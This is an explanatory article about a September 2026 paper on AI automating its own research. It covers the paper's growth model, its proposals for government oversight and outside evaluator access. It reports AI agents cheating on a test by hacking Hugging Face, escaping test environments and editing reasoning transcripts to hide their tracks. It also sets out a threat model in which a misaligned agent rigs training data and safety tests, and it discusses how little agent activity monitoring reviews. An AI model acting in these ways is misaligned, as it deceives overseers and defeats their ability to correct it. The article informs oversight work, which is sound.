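# The September 2026 paper on self-accelerating AI, and outside access to OpenAI and Anthropic

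## Who wrote the paper, and what the reported plan and its catch are

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AI is on track to take over most AI research and development (R&D) within a few years, that progress could then accelerate sharply, and that governments should prepare now. A week later, in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Amanda Caswell reported on a plan by the two companies under which outside experts could help investigate dangerous behaviour by AI systems. The catch, she reported, is that the companies would still control the experts' access.

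The paper and the plan are easy to confuse because they made news a week apart and OpenAI and Anthropic appear in both. The paper makes recommendations to governments and commits no company to anything. The plan is the two companies' promise to admit outside evaluators, meaning people or organisations independent of an AI company who test its models or examine its practices. The companies offer this access voluntarily, while Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider making it compulsory.

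### The authors and their employers

GovAI, an AI policy think tank, and the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (CASP) at the University of Cambridge published the paper. GovAI's summary page, which has the same title, gives the publication date and links to a copy on CASP's website. The authors list the following affiliations.

| Group | Authors |
|---|---|
| AI and software companies | Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI); Jack Clark (Anthropic); Anton Korinek (University of Virginia and Anthropic); Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
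| CASP | Christoph Winter (also Institute for Law & AI); Sören Mindermann |
| Other universities and academic institutes | Geoffrey Hinton and Sheila McIlraith (University of Toronto and Vector Institute); Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Université de Montréal and LawZero); Andrew Barto (University of Massachusetts Amherst); Dawn Song (University of California, Berkeley); Jeff Clune (University of British Columbia and Vector Institute); Thore Graepel (University College London); Hilary Greaves, Ben Bariach and Philip Torr (University of Oxford) |
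| Think tanks and other organisations | Alan Chan (GovAI); Sam Manning (GovAI and Foundation for American Innovation); Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation); Tom Davidson (Forethought); Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute); Girish Sastry (Guidelight) |

Three of the 22 therefore list a tie to OpenAI or Anthropic. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Korinek holds posts at both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. The table slightly understates the industry's presence, because Song lists only a Berkeley affiliation but is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web.

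Nothing in the paper suggests that any of these people speak for their employers. They give their affiliations without claiming any company's endorsement, and Stan reported that they wrote in a personal capacity. Pachocki's and Clark's names are good evidence that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic take the possibility of runaway AI progress seriously, but they are no evidence that either company has agreed to compulsory inspections or to anything else on the paper's list.

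The companies also supplied some of the paper's evidence. To show how far automation has gone, Chan and colleagues rely on figures that Anthropic compiled about its own staff and models, including AI's share of the company's approved code. That number comes from a June 2026 publication that Clark wrote with one co-author. Only Anthropic could have counted, so the source is no reason to reject the number. But Chan and colleagues, who ask for independent information about AI companies, had to rely on what the companies chose to release.

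Chan, the lead author, and Manning spoke publicly for the paper. GovAI's profile page *Alan Chan* describes Chan as a Senior Research Fellow who works mainly on the governance of AI agents and has a doctorate from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio also lists as an affiliation. The paper cites an earlier work on measuring the automation of AI R&D that Chan wrote with Greaves and three others in March 2026. Manning also works at GovAI and has a second affiliation at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works. Neither Chan nor Manning lists a post at an AI company.

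### What happens inside the companies before a release

A company's staff may work with an AI model for some time before the company releases it to the public. Internal AI use is a company's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research, testing and operations. It matters most at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Chan and colleagues point out that the systems relevant to automated AI research are used inside these companies first, so a great deal of automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it.

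AI agents do much of that internal work. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code terminal or a browser. A chatbot asked about a software bug gives a written answer, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, perhaps for hours and with nobody watching each step. An agent can also do damage that a written answer cannot, because its commands run on real computers, some of which are connected to the internet.

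Companies try to contain this with safeguards, which block, limit or watch what a model does. A filter may stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, monitoring software may scan an agent's activity and alert a human, and a restricted network may keep an agent off the internet. A company can run the same model with different safeguards in different places, so the version the public uses may have protections that the version in the company's own test environment lacks.

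Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on the test, but not by attacking another company. How much such behaviour reveals about a model is open to dispute. Caswell, in *AI gone wild*, was fairly relaxed about incidents of this kind, arguing that they expose ambiguities in the developers' instructions and so help engineers build tighter safeguards. That view is less comforting if agents also try to hide what they have done, since ambiguous instructions do not obviously explain concealment.

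Deciding between such readings is the job of an outside evaluator, someone who can look at the records and has no stake in the answer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is the one mentioned most often in 2026. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were independent in that OpenAI did not employ them, but that kind of independence does not give an evaluator a right of access to the company.

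### The plan and its catch

Tom's Guide published Caswell's article as a feature on 5 October 2026. The headline attributes the plan to OpenAI and Anthropic, not to Chan, Manning or their co-authors, and the line beneath it gives the catch: "big tech still controls the access". Caswell opens with the break-in at Hugging Face and with Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests.

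Company control of access should count as a catch because evaluators of an unreleased model depend on the company for evidence. Anyone with an account can question a released model, and researchers constantly do so without asking permission. Outsiders cannot do this with an unreleased model, and its activity logs, safeguard settings and the staff who ran the test are all inside the company. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent did on a particular day has to ask the company, which can answer in full, in part, late or not at all. The company can also choose which evaluators to invite. A favourable finding may still be correct, but readers cannot easily tell whether the record is clean or the company was selective about the evidence or the evaluators.

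Some limits on access would be reasonable under any arrangement. A frontier AI company's records contain trade secrets, details of security weaknesses and possibly customers' data, and an evaluator who could publish all of it would create new dangers. The serious dispute is over who sets the limits and whether anyone outside the company can check that they are no stricter than necessary.

The companies' motives were already under suspicion before Caswell wrote. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a wire story published the same day as the paper, reported the two companies' warnings that their own systems could endanger humanity. It also raised the question of what they had to gain, and its headline described them as seeking to shape how AI is controlled. A company that warns of a danger and then designs its own inspection invites that question even if it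 is sincere.

### The briefing of 29 September

The day after publication, Chan and Manning met reporters in Washington. The paper is mostly about a future risk, but Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune, in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that the two spent most of the briefing on what they said was already going wrong. The article's title comes from Chan, who said of the companies, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models."

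Chan criticized how the companies handle models that are still used only internally. He said these models may not have had much safety testing and that the companies had not deployed internal safeguards for them. He mentioned models running with "cyber safeguards off" and too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points). He said these problems were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not link them to a particular one.

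Gioino put this more strongly, writing that the most powerful models "often" run inside the companies with key safeguards off. The public record supports part of that. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Both admissions concern cybersecurity tests, where companies have an understandable reason to remove safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. That reason does not apply to ordinary research and engineering work, and the admissions do not show how often unprotected models do such work. Nobody outside the companies is well placed to know, which lends some support to Chan's broader point about trust.

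Protections can also fail when they are left on. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.

Chan also concluded from the incidents that the safety tests companies publish when they release a model "maybe have not been representative" of where the models had been used. A published test covers a model with a particular set of tools and protections. If the company's researchers use the same model with more tools, wider permissions and fewer filters, the published result may be accurate but give little information about the model's most dangerous use. An outside evaluator who sees only the release version would also learn little about that use.

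Manning raised a problem that access alone would not solve. He said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks by modifying their reasoning transcripts, the written record of a model's intermediate steps. Investigators rely heavily on these records. There are also too many of them for people to read unaided, and the AI tools that investigators used to go through them were, in Chan's words, "super, super unreliable". Song had told The Wall Street Journal that monitoring AI agents now takes AI because human ability alone is no longer enough, a point that 정 (2026) relayed to South Korean readers in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* ("The age in which AI develops AI"). If Song and Chan are both right, evaluators need AI tools that are not yet reliable, and full access to OpenAI would not change that.

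### How the press received the paper

Reporters led with the names. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, published by the news site Axios on the morning the paper came out, Olson (2026) named Hinton and the other winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft. Hinton has been warning about AI since he left Google. Stan likewise opened with OpenAI's chief scientist and the Anthropic co-founder.

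The timing also helped, because the paper appeared amid reports of incidents that had already happened. A year earlier, it might have been taken for speculation. Axios had recently revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm. OpenAI had also disclosed another escape by its agents the week before the briefing, and had paused training for the second time in three months.

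Coverage of the paper's substance was mostly careful, though it sometimes stated claims more firmly than the paper does. Olson wrote that, according to Chan and colleagues, self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion, the paper's term for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Later in the same article, Olson describes that outcome as far from certain and lists what could prevent it, including limits on computing power and long training runs. 정 told readers that AI could automate most months-long AI research projects within two years. Chan and colleagues give a similar date, mid-2028, but they base it on "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends", and they write about the intelligence explosion itself in the conditional, starting with the title.

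## The forecast that AI will speed up its own development

The forecast starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems get better at AI research, enlarging the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Chan and colleagues expect the loop to run mainly through software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into a model. Software improvements can go straight back into the research process, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of computing hardware (compute) stays roughly constant and progress accelerates through better use of it.

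Frontier AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, but a company can run as many copies of an AI model as its compute allows. Chan and colleagues estimate how large this AI workforce could get by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten.

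This estimate is generous because it assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI will devote all its compute for running models to research, leaving none for customers. Still, the low end of the range is hundreds of times the size of the human workforce, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong.

Even at today's pace of efficiency gains, Chan and colleagues expect the workforce to then grow a hundredfold within months or years. The population of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Chip design has a similar loop, because better chips power better design tools. But AI may be able to take over more of the work, so each advance would speed up a larger share of the research.

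### How much of the work AI already does

The most specific figures come from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is a better measure of AI's contribution to research, because AI can write most of the code while engineers still make every design decision.

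OpenAI and Google have described their own use of AI more loosely. OpenAI reported that AI assists practically all parts of the company. Google reported that it assists almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, though "to different degrees". By September, OpenAI was reporting that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days, according to the summary that Chan and colleagues published with the paper.

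The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people have read too much into Anthropic's chart of these levels of automation. The top level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. His main objection is that delegating tasks is far from automating a whole process, and that even an automated process may not speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. A year ago many people expected this to make output explode, but these teams ship moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and progress limited by how fast people do the work in between that is hard to specify.

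That precedent is a reason for caution, although AI research has more clear measures of success than most work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot on one such task, making a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison is between two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. However, few research questions have results as easy to measure as a script's running time.

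Citing a July 2026 analysis by Tom Cunningham and others, Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automation are still below the threshold for the explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Diminishing returns

In many fields, progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work. An explosion requires the AI workforce to grow fast enough to outweigh both effects.

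Chan and colleagues measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software quality eventually doubles each time the research workforce doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce. Progress then accelerates if r is above one, holds steady if r is exactly one, and fades if r is below one.

The Supplementary Materials derive this from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

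dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much the pace rises when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) says how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Substituting that into the equation gives:

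dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate of software quality is therefore c × A^(λ−β), which rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β. Since r is λ divided by β, that is the same as saying that r must be above 1.

The derivation leaves out bottlenecks in compute or data. It also assumes that when better software makes AI systems more capable instead of cheaper to run, a given gain in capability counts as a proportional gain in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

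The values come from a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A recent estimate is that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second would take about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

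Those 17 months start at full automation, whenever that comes, and are calculated using the average value of r. The same equation gives very different results for other values of r. In the table, β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling stays at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% | Tenfold after about 9 months |
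| 1.39 | 76% | Tenfold after about 17 months |
| 1.2 | 87% | Tenfold after about 2.6 years |
| 1.05 | 97% | Tenfold after about 10 years |
| 1 | 100% | Never changes |
| 0.73 | 121% | Halves in just under 2 years |
| 0.38 | 154% | Halves in about 8 months |

The times for values of r near 1 are optimistic. With r at 1.05, software quality would have to double about 66 times, an improvement by a factor of nearly 10^20, before the pace of progress rose tenfold. AI would almost certainly reach a physical limit first, so an r this close to 1 meets the mathematical condition for an explosion without producing a noticeable one. With r at 1.39, the required improvement is only about 370-fold.

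The two lowest values in the table are the lower ends of two of the three 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The three intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The central estimates favour acceleration, but in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fades. Chan and colleagues say the uncertainty is substantial but put these intervals in an endnote, where a reader of the "about five weeks" result could easily miss them.

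The λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6. Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that λ is at most 1 in the growth theory behind the equation, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. This is not a proper re-estimate, since a different λ might come with a different β, but it shows how much the result depends on a value that is hard to reconcile with one of the frictions Chan and colleagues list themselves.

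Growth in compute may be part of the explanation. The historical data come from years in which companies were also adding hardware very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high, but they also give reasons it could look too low, such as the omission of improvements made after a model's main training run. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measure the number of researchers by counting people who publish papers, so their result depends on how broadly the field is defined. Existing estimates also use the efficiency of training models, although the number of AI researchers a company's hardware can support depends on the efficiency of running them.

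### Compute and data

An AI workforce could come up with ideas faster than a company could test them, because testing ideas in AI research usually requires compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's 2025 paper *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* on this point. If the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-scale training in the same proportion.

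The forecast depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do it. But some methods show their value only at large scale. For example, transformers, the design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains when trained with a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data. This is a significant concession, because if small experiments can't stand in for large ones, the explosion won't happen unless companies keep adding hardware.

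In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, took this as evidence against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck in *Updates from METR report* (2026), because progress had sped up when research labour accelerated but the growth of compute did not. Davidson still thought that compute could become the bottleneck a bit later, and had always found that version of the view the most plausible.

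Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the stock of internet text will no longer grow fast enough to sustain even today's pace, and people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around this by letting models make their own attempts and learn from whether those succeed. The method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change some code and quickly see whether training improved. It is less suited to biology, where feedback often comes from slow, expensive experiments.

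The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar divide. Progress had accelerated on three metrics, but all three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. The loop could therefore produce systems that are very good at AI engineering long before they are as good at other work.

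### Long training runs

Some steps in AI development take time no matter how many researchers a company has. A training run can last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues say they lack direct evidence on how much this would delay an explosion. Ord analyzes the problem mathematically using what he calls the generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

Ord illustrates the extreme case with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, computer speed has doubled infinitely many times and its growth curve is vertical, which mathematicians call a singularity. Equations like the one Chan and colleagues use produce a singularity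 whenever r is above 1, because they treat the feedback as continuous, as if every improvement instantly helped to produce the next.

Real AI improvements come in discrete steps. Ord proves that in this case a singularity requires AI capability to grow without bound and generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Ord regards this as the default outcome of accelerating feedback, and a singularity as much harder to reach than recent economic models imply.

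In the worked example, the distinction already matters once progress is ten times as fast. Software quality then has to double about every two weeks, so a company that still needed three months for each training run would have to get roughly a hundredfold improvement out of every run. If each doubling kept taking 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite roughly two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit.

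It might avoid this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by making training so efficient that the runs get shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both and say it is unclear how far either can go. Ord expects each kind of loop to have some minimum duration. In his view, progress would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and eventually level off.

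This picture allows for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, because compressing years into months requires a large but finite speed-up. The size of the speed-up would depend on the slowest step that AI cannot skip, and nobody has good measurements of that step.

### Tasks that are hard to automate

A few tasks that only people can do might also hold back everything else. Chan and colleagues argue that this need not happen, citing a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Korinek and two others, which finds that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. That result is theoretical, and because it covers automated hardware research as well as software, it does not quite match the scenario in which compute stays constant. Chan and colleagues also say they have no empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult.

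*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. In this method, which the paper calls a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

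The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had completed all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions close to those of the human authors. But they then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they finished with time left and more than half of the model credit unspent.

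Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a strict limit on length. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

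This is a problem for an argument that converts a number of tokens into an equivalent number of researchers. An agent that can run any experiment but cannot recognise a dead end is less useful than a researcher, and running a million of them might mainly produce more dead ends. Chan and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that in a test of this kind, one of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

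Two papers are a tiny sample, though. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released better models since the study, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Narayanan, who worked on the study, accepts that AI could soon overcome these particular weaknesses.

METR's measurements are the best reason to expect AI to speed up its own development. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6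 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Chan and colleagues base their mid-2028 date for months-long projects on an earlier version of this trend. The new figures support that date if the trend holds. Doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours gives a horizon of more than 1,000 hours by mid-2028, or over six months of full-time work. At the slower pace METR measured up to 2025, doubling every seven months, the horizon would be about 180 hours, or roughly one month. The earlier data also relied mostly on estimated human times for long tasks, since METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set that Chan and colleagues used.

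The greater difficulty is that time horizons describe tasks with clear instructions and answers that software can check. For its November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the weakness seen in the shadow evaluations remained in November, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

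Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

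If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would push the forecast date back by only about 18 months, from mid-2028 to the end of 2029. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

### How strong the forecast is

Forecasters drew very different conclusions from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term roughly for the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

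Davidson was more cautious. He considered the assessment strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which he said "still could go either way". A similar judgment seems about right for the paper. There is strong evidence that AI will do most of the engineering in AI research within a few years, and much of the change has already happened at Anthropic. Full automation by 2028 is possible, but it requires AI to acquire research judgment that it had not shown by November 2026. The explosion is a serious possibility but no more than that, because r may be below 1, small experiments may not be good enough, and there may be no way around three-month training runs.

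A smaller speed-up could happen under much less demanding conditions. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI fully automates the research, even if it accelerates no further, and doubts that society could handle even that. Estimating r more precisely would require data on how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Most of that data is available only inside the companies.

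## What the paper asks governments to do

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming. An explosion would move faster than legislatures and regulators normally do, so governments would have to design measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. Even a government that thought an explosion unlikely could reasonably require companies to report how much of their research AI does, though it would need far stronger evidence before ordering them to stop.

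### The dangers behind the proposals

One danger is that AI advances faster than society can adapt. AI could help people design viruses, attack computer networks or replace workers years earlier than anyone had planned, which would also leave less time to agree not to build something. The problem is worst where defence depends on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and administer them one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up, although their organisations may still be slow to act.

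Checks on power could also weaken. Courts, rival companies and foreign states can restrain a person or group only while that person or group cannot vastly outthink them. An intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might be tempted to strike first. Within a country, a group with secret access to the best systems could use them to win over key officials. A government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

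Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could preserve some balance, and cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. But if progress ran ten times as fast, a four-month lag would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, contain or stop an AI system, is the danger most directly relevant to outside access. It could happen if a system escapes. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment to attack Hugging Face, and more capable systems might keep running outside the company's computers, in networks that are hard to shut down. Chan and colleagues write that, at the extreme, loss of control could lead to human extinction.

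It could also happen without any escape, if a flawed system helps to build the next one. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call this a "misalignment cycle" in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Suppose a company lets agents produce training data, score a new model's answers and run its safety tests, and one of those agents is misaligned without anyone knowing. The agent could tamper with the data or the scoring so that the new model learns the same unwanted aims, then rig the safety tests so that staff see nothing wrong. The company would then use the new model to help build a more capable successor, which would inherit the flaw.

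They present evidence that the conditions that would allow such a cycle are partly in place, but not that one has occurred. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. Monitoring software there flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one transcript in a million. This low rate matters because monitoring software can share the blind spots of the agents it watches, so it may miss important activity. Standard safety tests have also failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

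People may lose the skill to check AI's work, as well as the time to do it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, while people read results and review reports.

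### Visibility

The first priority is for governments to find out what is going on. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments pay for independent measurement and require companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. Some of the data, such as the breakdown of research spending needed to estimate r, would help show whether an explosion is possible. Other data, such as AI's share of research contributions, would show whether one had started. Companies would also report how they oversee their internal AI use, what part AI plays in major research decisions, and any incidents.

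Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe 14 such indicators. One of the simplest is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

A company that spends $4 billion on compute for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people. It could also rise because the company started a larger training run or because computing became more expensive, so a rise alone is weak evidence of automation. If the company also reported how it used its compute, and most of the increase went to running agents internally, automation would be the more likely explanation.

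Other indicators concern what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by giving them better tools and more time. The table lists six of the 14 indicators.

| Indicator | What a company would record | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
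|---|---|---|---|
| Use of compute | How much goes to training, experiments, internal agents and customers | A shift towards internal agents suggests more automation | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent doing research and hours spent directing or checking AI | Whether people have become supervisors, and how much they check | Hours do not measure attention |
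| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval, such as starting a training run | How much authority agents have | Practice may differ from policy |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff reports on AI's part in each major decision | Where an AI error would do most damage | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Whether monitoring would notice real sabotage | Says nothing about whether AI would try it unprompted |
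| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Misses attempts that nobody detects |

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Data on compute use would show competitors how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, which might yield only industry-wide totals. Nonprofit researchers could estimate a few indicators, such as the number of researchers at each company, from public sources.

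Confidential reporting would still require governments to trust the companies, which would collect most of the numbers themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. This is the best argument for the more intrusive options in the September paper. Governments could require independent testing before a company starts using a model internally, or place auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. Testing before internal use would be a big change, because safety rules often apply only when a company releases a model to the public. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the recent incidents involved unreleased models.

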